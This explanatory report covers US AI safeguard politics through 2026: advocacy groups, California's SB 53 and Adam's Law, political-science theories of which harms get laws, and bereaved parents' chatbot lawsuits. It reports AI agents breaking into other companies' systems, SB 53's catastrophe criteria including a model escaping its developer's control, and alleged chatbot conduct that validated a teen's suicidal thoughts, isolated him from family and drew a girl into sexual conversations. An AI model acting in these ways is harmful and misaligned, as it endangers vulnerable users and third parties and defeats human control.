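# Victims, advocacy groups and funders behind AI safeguards: which harms drew binding law

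## Which groups pressed for AI safeguards, and what counts as a binding law?

AI safeguards are rules that require the makers and users of artificial intelligence to prevent harm or be held accountable for it. In the United States between 2019 and 2026, parents, civil-rights groups, consumer advocates, performers and unions pressed for protection from harms that were already happening. A smaller group of researchers, philanthropies and people close to the AI companies pressed for rules to prevent catastrophes.

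In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom acted on both child safety and the risks of powerful AI models within eight days. On 10 September he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, at a press conference where Maria Raine held a photograph of her son Adam (Wiener 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). Adam had died by suicide in 2025, at 16, after what legislators describe as coaching by ChatGPT, and one of the new laws is named after him. On 18 September, after reports that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave state officials until 16 November to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws, including a "kill switch" for the most powerful models.

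The bills put duties on companies, while the order required officials to send the governor advice. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reported that the advice was unveiled in November. But the recommendations were still not law at the start of December, and Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare for rules the legislature had not yet passed, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

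### The groups

A constituency for AI law is the people who feel or fear a harm, together with the groups that organise and speak for them. Unions answer to members who pay dues and vote, legal organisations answer to clients, and some research and advocacy nonprofits answer only to donors. Those nonprofits have no membership that a legislator could count to judge how many voters support them.

Parents such as Matthew and Maria Raine speak for children they have lost. Several have also sued chatbot companies. Child-safety organisations such as Common Sense Media work alongside them. Common Sense Media is a San Francisco nonprofit that rates films and apps for families. It has readers and donors but no voting members.

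Civil-rights groups speak for people wrongly denied a job, a flat or a loan because of software, or wrongly matched by it to a suspect's photograph. The American Civil Liberties Union has both dues-paying members and clients, while the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law works mainly through clients. These groups spend little on elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), an overview of the camps in American AI politics, describes the "AI Ethics" camp, the closest to these groups, as having influence but no political spending in the 2026 midterm elections.

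Consumer advocates speak for people who buy or use digital products. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen have paying supporters, while Tech Oversight California is a pressure group that targets large technology companies. Advocates for users do not always agree with advocates for children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with its own members, had urged Newsom to veto one of the bills he signed in Sausalito, a law on "addictive" social media, because it thought the definitions were so broad that they would shut under-16s out of social media altogether (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

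Performers and writers organise through unions, chiefly SAG-AFTRA for actors and the Writers Guild of America for screenwriters. These unions represent people whose faces, voices and scripts AI can copy. Their members vote on contracts and can strike, so the unions can put pressure on employers in a way a nonprofit cannot.

Other unions represent workers who fear that AI will replace, monitor or manage them. The Service Employees International Union organises care workers, cleaners and public employees, and the American Federation of Teachers organises school staff. Some unions also spend money on elections. Gage lists the teachers' federation among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that tries to make donations from the AI industry a liability for politicians. The group also draws support from employees of AI companies.

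The organisations concerned with catastrophe speak for people whom AI might kill or injure in future. That could be anyone, but there are no victims yet who can testify at a hearing. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Secure AI Project depend on donors. Encode Justice, which students founded, has both donors and volunteers. Some of the money comes from the AI industry. Gage records that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action.

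### Present harm and catastrophic risk

A present harm is an injury that AI is already causing or aiding: discrimination, fraud, harm to children, or sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). A catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or vast damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

California has set numerical thresholds for the second idea. Its 2025 law on the most powerful models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things listed in the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime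 that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Theft by false pretence is among those crimes. An AI agent that swindles people out of a million dollars on its own initiative does a present harm, and the same kind of act could meet the statutory definition of catastrophe if it took more than a billion dollars in one incident. The break-ins behind Newsom's September order also blur the distinction between present harm and catastrophic risk. The companies whose systems the agents entered were real victims, but the order treats the break-ins mainly as warnings of something worse.

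The groups also overlap, and are better understood as differing in emphasis than as opposing camps. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and Tech Oversight California among the supporters of SB 53, alongside groups that worry about AI going rogue. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's official backers, campaigns mostly on incomes and corporate power. Encode Justice, another backer, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have used risk-scoring tools to help decide who waits for trial in jail.

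The emphasis still matters once a legislature writes it into law. A single death like Adam Raine's falls below the threshold of 50, so a law with that threshold gives his parents no remedy.

### From promise to statute

The weakest safeguard is a company's voluntary promise. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it found that some developers' reporting was too uneven to protect the public. A company can also rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, and usually damages only its reputation unless someone can show that it deceived its customers.

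An executive order is an instruction from a governor or president to the agencies they oversee. It binds officials and affects companies only indirectly. An earlier Newsom order, which the governor's office announced in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), set out to explore stricter standards for firms that want to sell AI to California. Firms that don't sell to the state can ignore it. The September order ends with a standard clause under which no one has a right to enforce it against the state, and the next governor can cancel either order.

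Agency rules bind companies, but an agency can regulate only as far as a statute allows, and legislatures often grant little authority. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version removed this power and instead required the Department of Technology to write a yearly report with recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

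Binding law means a statute or regulation that imposes a duty and provides a penalty or remedy for breaking it. Promises and most executive orders don't meet that definition. A statute is also firmer than either, because it lasts until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a federal measure displaces it.

Collective agreements fall outside the ladder. A union and a group of employers sign a contract that covers only the parties and the workers they employ. The union enforces it through grievances and arbitration. The contract is not binding law in the sense just given, because no legislature or agency made the rule. But an employer that breaks it can still have to pay, and it can take effect before any legislature acts.

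### Judging a law's strength

Two statutes can both count as binding law and differ enormously in what they do. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether each one requires conduct or only disclosure, who can enforce it, and whether it is in force.

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models and has revenue above $500 million a year) must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. The Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standard for what the documents contain. The company writes its own framework, but the statute requires it to comply with that framework, so its commitments become binding once published. The statute itself sets a few duties, such as reporting a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

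Adam's Law regulates conduct much more extensively. It applies to companion chatbots, which are conversational systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the bill's authors, lists default time limits that only a parent can change, notice to parents of a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, and liability for failing to take reasonable measures against sexual, manipulative or self-harm content.

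Lobbying tends to push bills the other way, from regulating conduct towards requiring disclosure. For example, Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* describes how a bill to protect Californians from higher electricity rates caused by data centres was reduced, after industry lobbying, to an order for a report.

A conduct rule works only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. New York's companion-chatbot law of October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, when the user is a child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, said that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

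The main difference in enforcement is whether a law leaves it to a public official or includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves. An attorney general has a limited staff and many other cases, and may prefer not to confront a large employer, while families have no such reasons to hold back. SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general alone. New York's chatbot law also relies on the attorney general, who can seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data. Adam's Law lets families sue, but only over its duties on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. The press release does not include the law's risk assessments or advertising limits among the duties families can sue over.

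SB 53's maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill moved through the legislature. For each violation, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the law's fuller duties, and a negligible share for the biggest developers.

A governor's signature makes a law, but its duties may start much later, and in the meantime a legislature can postpone them or a court can block them. SB 53 took effect in 2026. New York's ban starts on 1 January 2027. The age checks in Adam's Law rely on a signal from phones and other devices that a separate California statute requires only from 2027.

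### How a bill becomes law

In nearly every state, a legislator introduces a bill, committees amend it, and two chambers must pass the same text by majority vote. The governor can then sign it into law or veto it. California's governor can also let a bill become law without a signature, though CalMatters notes that this rarely happens. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's have not done so in more than forty years.

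A veto there is therefore close to final for a bill, but the idea can return in a later measure. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to restrict children's access to chatbots and signed a narrower one, as Pluribus News reported in *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*. Less than a year later Bauer-Kahan co-authored Adam's Law, which builds on the vetoed bill. The kill switch from SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that Newsom vetoed, also came back in the September 2026 order, as Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

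In Congress and most states, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author, and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation or official that proposes the bill and works for its passage. Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) follows the Californian usage. It attributes a bill on social media warnings to Bauer-Kahan and lists the nonprofit and the state attorney general as sponsors. Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025) uses the national sense and calls a California legislator the sponsor. The Californian usage helps anyone tracing influence, because it puts the groups behind a bill on the public record. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, according to an article by Wiener reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost (2026). Encode Justice,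 Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53.

Federal bills follow a similar path through the House of Representatives and the Senate to the president, but most also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. Few AI bills have passed, and the main exception is a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills pending in September 2026. Two weeks later, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the November elections.

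So states took most of the action. They could already use their consumer-protection laws against AI companies, and eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026. Their legislatures could also act quickly when the parties agreed. Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. President Donald Trump warned states against regulating AI, and Congress can pass laws that displace state laws on the same subject, a power called pre-emption. Levy reported that even the governors who signed these laws acknowledge that the federal government could do more about the dangers of AI than any state can.

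## What does research on politics predict about which harms get laws?

Adam's Law passed almost unopposed, while California's kill switch for AI models remained a recommendation. Several theories of politics would predict a gap like this, based on how well the affected people are organised, the emotional effect of a dead child's photograph, or who had the money. This section sets out the theories before the record because anyone who already knows the outcomes can make almost any of them fit.

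### Why large groups stay quiet

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, though most students of politics assumed they would. He pointed out that a law is a collective good, which benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member would therefore rather leave the work to others.

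According to the argument, one member of a group will pay the entire cost alone to secure a shared gain if that member's share of the gain is greater than the cost. In symbols, the member will pay if F × V > C, or equivalently if F > C/V, where V is the whole group's gain, C is the cost of securing it, and F is the fraction of the gain that goes to that member.

Suppose a bill would cost five equally large AI companies $1 billion in total, and a campaign to defeat it costs $20 million. The campaign's cost as a fraction of the bill's cost (C/V) is then 0.02, and each company's share is 0.2. Any one of them would save $200 million by spending $20 million, so it would pay for the campaign even if the other four did nothing.

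Now suppose the same bill is worth $50 to each of 30 million parents. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, 50% more than the companies would lose, so a $20 million campaign for the bill would be well worth the money to them as a group. But no single parent would spend $20 million to gain $50. Four million parents could fund the campaign by giving $5 each, yet each has little reason to give, because one parent's $5 makes no noticeable difference and she gets her $50 if the bill passes whether she gave or not.

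Small groups have a milder version of the same problem. A company acting alone stops spending on lobbying when another dollar would save it only a dollar, even though that dollar would save the five companies five dollars in total. If one company is much larger than the rest, it pays most of the cost while the others benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

According to Olson, large groups that organise either compel people to join or offer "selective incentives", meaning benefits that only contributors receive. Unions do both, and their lobbying is a by-product. Actors join SAG-AFTRA for work and contracts, and the union can then use the same staff and dues to lobby on AI. The groups that Olson called "forgotten", such as consumers and migrant farm workers, have no such organisation. Job applicants rejected by screening software would be a modern example,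 because they are scattered and many don't know that software was involved.

If Olson is right, harms to union members should lead to laws sooner than harms to applicants or consumers, and protection against catastrophe should be the least likely to become law because its expected benefit is small for each person and spread across everyone.

Olson thought his theory was of little use for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. Much AI advocacy fits that description. For example, Adam's Law cannot help Adam Raine, and donors to the Center for AI Safety give mostly on behalf of other people.

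In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson suggests why some people might give anyway. If someone expects an infinite benefit, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, can be worth more than the cost of contributing. Olson wasn't sure that this was the best way to understand such groups. But the same reasoning applies to an enormous loss, so a person who believes that AI may kill everyone could rationally give money where the parent in the example would not.

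In a 1971 appendix, he also accepted the economist Richard Wagner's point that unorganised people still vote, and a politician who wants their votes may act for them without being lobbied. This matters for parents, who are numerous and easy for politicians to imagine.

### Who pays and who benefits

Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970, which Olson's logic would not have predicted. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that by this logic lawmakers should consistently neglect clean air, because the people who want it each gain only a little and are not organised, while the costs of regulation fall on a small number of companies.

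Political scientist James Q. Wilson's theory allows for such cases. In the late 1970s, Wilson sent students into regulatory agencies to test economic theories of regulation, chiefly the idea that industries capture their regulators. He thought those theories were misguided, according to *The Politics of Regulation*, a Contemporary Thinkers page on the resulting book. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that the classification applies to policy changes, based on how a new measure concentrates or disperses costs and benefits.

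Each of the four combinations has its own kind of politics, and AI laws fall into all of them:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: California's 2024 law on contracts for digital copies of performers, which set actors against studios | Client politics: Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from anyone who might copy them |
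| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: SB 53, which protects the public at the expense of a few frontier developers | Majoritarian politics: California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, which applies to anyone who uses a disguised bot to sell goods or sway votes |

A bill's supporters have the easiest task in client politics. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a Stanford GSB slide for business students, gives the example of river and harbour works, which enrich particular places at a cost taxpayers barely notice. In interest-group politics, both sides have reason to fight, so they will probably strike a bargain. Majoritarian measures, which no organised group does much to push or stop, pass when most people come to think them worthwhile.

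Entrepreneurial politics is the case where Wilson disagrees with Olson. The companies that would pay for the law are organised and alert, while the beneficiaries are neither, so it should usually fail. Wilson thought it could pass if a skilled entrepreneur (a legislator, campaigner or journalist) exposed a scandal or used a crisis, put the opponents on the defensive and tied the bill to values that nearly everyone shares.

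Wilson's table puts Adam's Law in the same cell as SB 53, because its costs fall on chatbot companies and its benefits go to children in general, most of whom will never be in danger from a chatbot. Wilson can explain why both laws passed, provided each had an entrepreneur, but the table alone can't explain why Adam's Law is stronger.

A harm's placement can also shift with how people see it. The benefits of banning sexual deepfakes look diffuse when the potential victims are anyone with a photograph online, but concentrated when a particular schoolgirl testifies about deepfakes of her.

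### Named victims

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical one in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He predicted that many strangers would mail money to help a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but that few people would donate if a state's hospitals declined for lack of a sales tax and preventable deaths rose slightly.

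Americans later behaved much as Schelling had described. When a small child named Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well in 1987, they sent more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003) observed in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care.

Their own experiments showed that people may give more to a victim who has already been chosen, even without knowing the victim's name. In one experiment, players who had kept their money could give some to players who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been determined than when it was about to be. Donors to a housing charity also gave more when told that the family "has been selected" than when the charity had yet to choose one, though nobody told them which family it was. On this evidence, the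 victims of a future AI catastrophe are at a disadvantage because it has not yet been determined who they will be, as well as because they are anonymous.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known demonstration that people give more to one identified victim than to many described by statistics. In the first study, experimenters paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey. The money came with a letter inviting them to donate any of it to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Others gave figures, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. People gave $2.83 on average after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

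The other half first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In a later study with 159 people, Rokia alone raised $2.38, the statistics alone $1.14, and the two together only $1.43. Thinking about the larger problem led people to give less to Rokia but no more to everyone else.

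Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifiability explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in appeals much like Rokia's, which asked for money and showed a photograph of a single child who was poor and not to blame. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those results, adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and found an average effect of almost exactly zero.

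They also repeated two of the four studies by Small and colleagues, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as a failure, with an estimated effect of 0.000. People may give more freely when the money is imaginary, so that test alone would not be conclusive. But the effect also failed to replicate in field experiments and a registered report, according to a review of research on giving described by Lake (2026) in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*.

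Even a robust effect on donations might not carry over to legislation. A donor to Rokia expects the money to reach her, but a legislator who votes for Adam's Law is protecting children whom nobody can name, even when the campaign features a named victim. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes research in which doctors were more likely to recommend a cheap extra test or an in-person visit when deciding about one patient than when setting policy for patients in general. Legislators, too, set general policy when they pass a statute. Legislatures also deliberate, at least some of the time, and deliberation reduced sympathy for Rokia.

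Bereaved parents, however, can do things that a photograph in a mailed appeal can't. They sue, which can make a company's internal documents public. They return to the capitol week after week and make it embarrassing to vote against a bill. The review that Lake describes did include one finding that held up under repeated testing, that asking people face to face raises more money, and a mother who meets with a committee chair is asking face to face. If victims turn out to matter in the AI record, these actions may explain it better than any quirk in how people value lives.

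### Harms without a public

Some policies have hardly any victims asking for them. Peter May, a political scientist, called these "policies without publics" in *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991). Preparation for natural disasters is a typical case. Nearly everyone would benefit, but few people other than scientists, engineers and officials pay attention between disasters. These experts can therefore shape policy with little interference, but they have no public support when a legislature cuts the budget or a town ignores the building code.

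The circle of researchers and philanthropies focused on catastrophic AI risk looks a lot like this. May's argument would predict technically detailed rules that require plans and reports, with weak enforcement, because there is no public to complain.

A disaster can change that for a while. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is the clearest example of such an event leading to a law. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

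Such events were not equally effective for every kind of disaster. After earthquakes, a community of seismologists and engineers was ready to argue for prevention. No comparable community existed for hurricanes, and members of Congress talked mostly about relief. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, well-organised groups on both sides fought over what it meant. An event seems to help advocates most when they already have a proposal and opponents can't easily explain away the damage.

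The 2026 break-ins by AI agents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they did limited damage but suggested that worse was possible. A prepared community and an old proposal, the kill switch from SB 1047, were already in place. By Birkland's account, the break-ins should have moved policy further than an ordinary year of expert warnings would.

Politicians may win few votes by preventing harm. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county results in American presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but the study detected no reward for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

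That is discouraging for anyone who wants a law against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But the comparison is imperfect, because relief gives voters money, while AI safety rules cost most voters nothing directly and let a politician be seen standing up to large companies. A governor might get credit for that even if the rules never prevent anything.

### Sympathy and status

Even an identifiable victim may get little help if the public thinks badly of people like him. In *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993), Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued that legislators respond to a group's reputation as well as its power, and described four positions a group can occupy.

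"Advantaged" groups, such as veterans and small businesses, are powerful and well regarded, and collect benefits easily. "Dependents", such as children, have public sympathy but little power. Politicians like to be seen helping them but often provide too little money to do so. "Contenders", such as big business and big unions, are powerful but distrusted. Legislators quietly give them benefits and publicly impose burdens that turn out to be weak. "Deviants", such as criminals, have neither power nor sympathy and mostly receive punishment.

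Schneider and Ingram's work gives sharper predictions for AI than the research on donations does. A man whom police wrongly arrest after a false face match is as identifiable as Adam Raine, but people first see him as a suspect. Schneider and Ingram would expect legislators to do more for Raine, who was a child. They would also expect a law against AI companies to sound tougher than it is.

The theory's weakness is that groups don't stay in one position. Children can't vote, but their parents can, and a movement of parents may turn a dependent group into an advantaged one. Civil-rights campaigners work to change the public image of the people they represent. Researchers who don't judge a group's reputation from evidence that predates the law risk inferring it from the outcome.

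### What money buys

According to public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, legislators want re-election, and interest groups can help them get it by offering votes and campaign money. In Wansley's (2015) summary of the theory, the strongest groups are concentrated and wealthy. Wansley advises that people who want regulation in the public interest should sometimes "fight fire with fire" by finding powerful private interests to back them.

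Researchers have had surprising difficulty detecting money's influence on policy. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and legislators' votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources won only slightly more often than by chance. On most of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

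It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, partly because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. This is strong evidence that money buys access, but the experiment did not track what the access achieved.

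Karam Kang, in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), estimated that lobbying spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law. The estimated average return was still more than 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

Studies of final votes probably also miss some of the influence. A count of votes would score the passage of California's weakened bill on data centres as a defeat for the industry, but lobbyists may have more effect on a bill's text or on whether it reaches a vote at all. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, since opponents need to stop it in only one of the committees and chambers it must pass through. Any influence of money on AI law should therefore appear mainly in bills that died or were weakened, and the size of a budget alone is not enough to show it.

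### The rival predictions

These theories overlap, and more than one could be right. It is best to define the measures beforehand so that the theories can't be made to fit every outcome. Here, a group counts as organised if it has members or clients, not just a mailing list. An identifiable victim is a person whom campaigners or legislators named while the bill was under debate. Money means recorded spending.

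- If organisation decides the matter, performers and unionised workers should win more than job applicants, tenants and consumers, whatever the severity of the harm. A strong law for people with no organisation behind them would count against Olson, unless politicians were plainly after their votes. So would repeated defeats for large unions at the hands of poorly organised opponents.

- On Wilson's theory, laws that burden a few AI companies for the benefit of the public should be rare, and should follow a scandal or crisis that some entrepreneur exploited. The damaging case would be a strict law of this kind that passed in a quiet year with no obvious champion.

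- If identifiable victims are what matters, harms with named victims should get laws sooner than equally serious harms known only from statistics, and the laws should give those victims a remedy. Named victims who testified for years and got nothing would be evidence against this. A tough law against catastrophe, with only forecasts behind it, would be worse for the theory.

- May's absent public, together with the voters whom Healy and Malhotra studied, should leave catastrophic risk with expert-written rules that rely on disclosure. Birkland would add that these rules advance in bursts after alarming events. Strict duties and heavy penalties, adopted before any such event and popular with voters, would contradict all of them.

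- Schneider and Ingram's theory predicts more for children than for criminal suspects, even when both have names and faces. It would be in trouble if people whom police wrongly arrested won strong and lasting protection while bills for children stalled, or if the laws that sounded harshest towards AI companies also proved the hardest on them in practice.

- If money decides, the better-funded side should usually get its way, most visibly by killing or weakening bills. A strong law that passed intact over heavy industry spending would count against that, and so would a richly funded campaign for catastrophic-risk rules that came away with little. A company's victory proves less than it seems to if the bill would have died anyway, as most bills do.

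## How did bereaved parents get chatbot laws passed?

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Over the next two years California passed two laws on chatbots and children, New York and several other states passed their own, and Congress passed none. Bereaved parents put the subject on the agenda but had much less say over the wording, which legislators worked out with child-safety groups and with companies that some of the parents were suing.

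### From a death to a hearing

Garcia alleged that Sewell had developed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI persona, and she blamed the company for his death. Suits like hers treat a chatbot as a defective product. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, plaintiffs usually claim that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the company knew of risks to children and gave no warning, and that it released the product without adequate safety tests.

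This approach avoids a problem that had long frustrated parents who sued social media companies. Federal law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. The system also stores those replies, so a parent who opens the account after a death can read exactly what the chatbot wrote.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that defence and let Garcia's case proceed as a product-liability claim, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true.

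Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. The complaint quoted the chat logs, and the Assembly committee reprinted part of Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT in its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, citing a newsletter's account of the complaint.

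Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, before either boy. Her family sued Character.AI in September 2025, alleging that its chatbots had manipulated her emotions, encouraged her isolation and drawn her into sexual conversations. Her case became part of the public argument only then, when reporters and legislators had a complaint to read.

On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent, who used a pseudonym, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Companies were already changing their products. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI had announced new safety features for teenagers after the Raine suit. It also suggested that some companies hoped to avoid federal regulation. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, Meta said it would stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers.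 In late October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. The settlements ended those cases before a jury could decide whether the chatbots had caused any of the deaths. In July 2026 the Assembly committee still wrote that ChatGPT had "allegedly" encouraged Adam, but the legislators behind Adam's Law present the coaching as fact in their statement in the California Senate press release. Legislators don't need a verdict to regulate a product, but the laws rest more on allegations and chat logs than on court findings.

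### What organised groups added

The Raines wrote to Governor Newsom in early October 2025, asking him to sign AB 1064, a chatbot bill. Another 153 bereaved parents wrote through Parents RISE!, a new group. Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025) publicised both letters and counted more than 90 organisations and individuals who had written in support.

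Most of this organizing had grown out of the fight over social media. The 153 parents had lost children to social media or AI, and they asked for both AB 1064 and a bill to put warning labels on social media. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both bills, and Common Sense Media sponsored them. A couple who had lost a son that April could join a campaign that already had a legislator, a sponsor and a bill awaiting the governor's decision.

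The organisations also supplied evidence beyond individual cases. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey which found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and that one in three had turned to chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. Although the survey did not measure injury, it let campaigners argue that the children in the lawsuits resembled millions of others.

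The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, offered legislators a ready-made draft, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states sent the main chatbot companies a list of 16 safeguards, along with parents' reports of chatbots that courted children or told them to keep secrets. The Assembly committee later marked the safeguards on that list that California's bill would address.

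In Oregon, the crisis-line charity Lines for Life led the campaign. It runs a service in which trained teenagers answer calls and messages from other teenagers, so its staff could describe what young people in distress say and where they turn. The charity's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) recounts months of work with other behavioural-health groups on the law, which requires chatbots to refer users in crisis to a helpline and companies to report data on those referrals to the state.

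### One signature and one veto

California legislators were already working on a chatbot bill when the Raines sued. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 had passed the state Senate 28 to 4 in June 2025, as Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reported. The lawsuit made chatbots much harder to ignore.

Legislators weakened SB 243 before passing it. The version that passed the Senate would have banned chatbots from manipulating users to keep them engaged, but the final law has no such general ban. Early versions also required outside audits. TechNet, a tech trade group, later told the Assembly committee that legislators had removed the audits "following industry engagement". Common Sense Media and some other child-safety groups withdrew their support over the late amendments.

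Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law requires every operator of a companion chatbot to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- disclose that the user is talking to AI;
- remind the user every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

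Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

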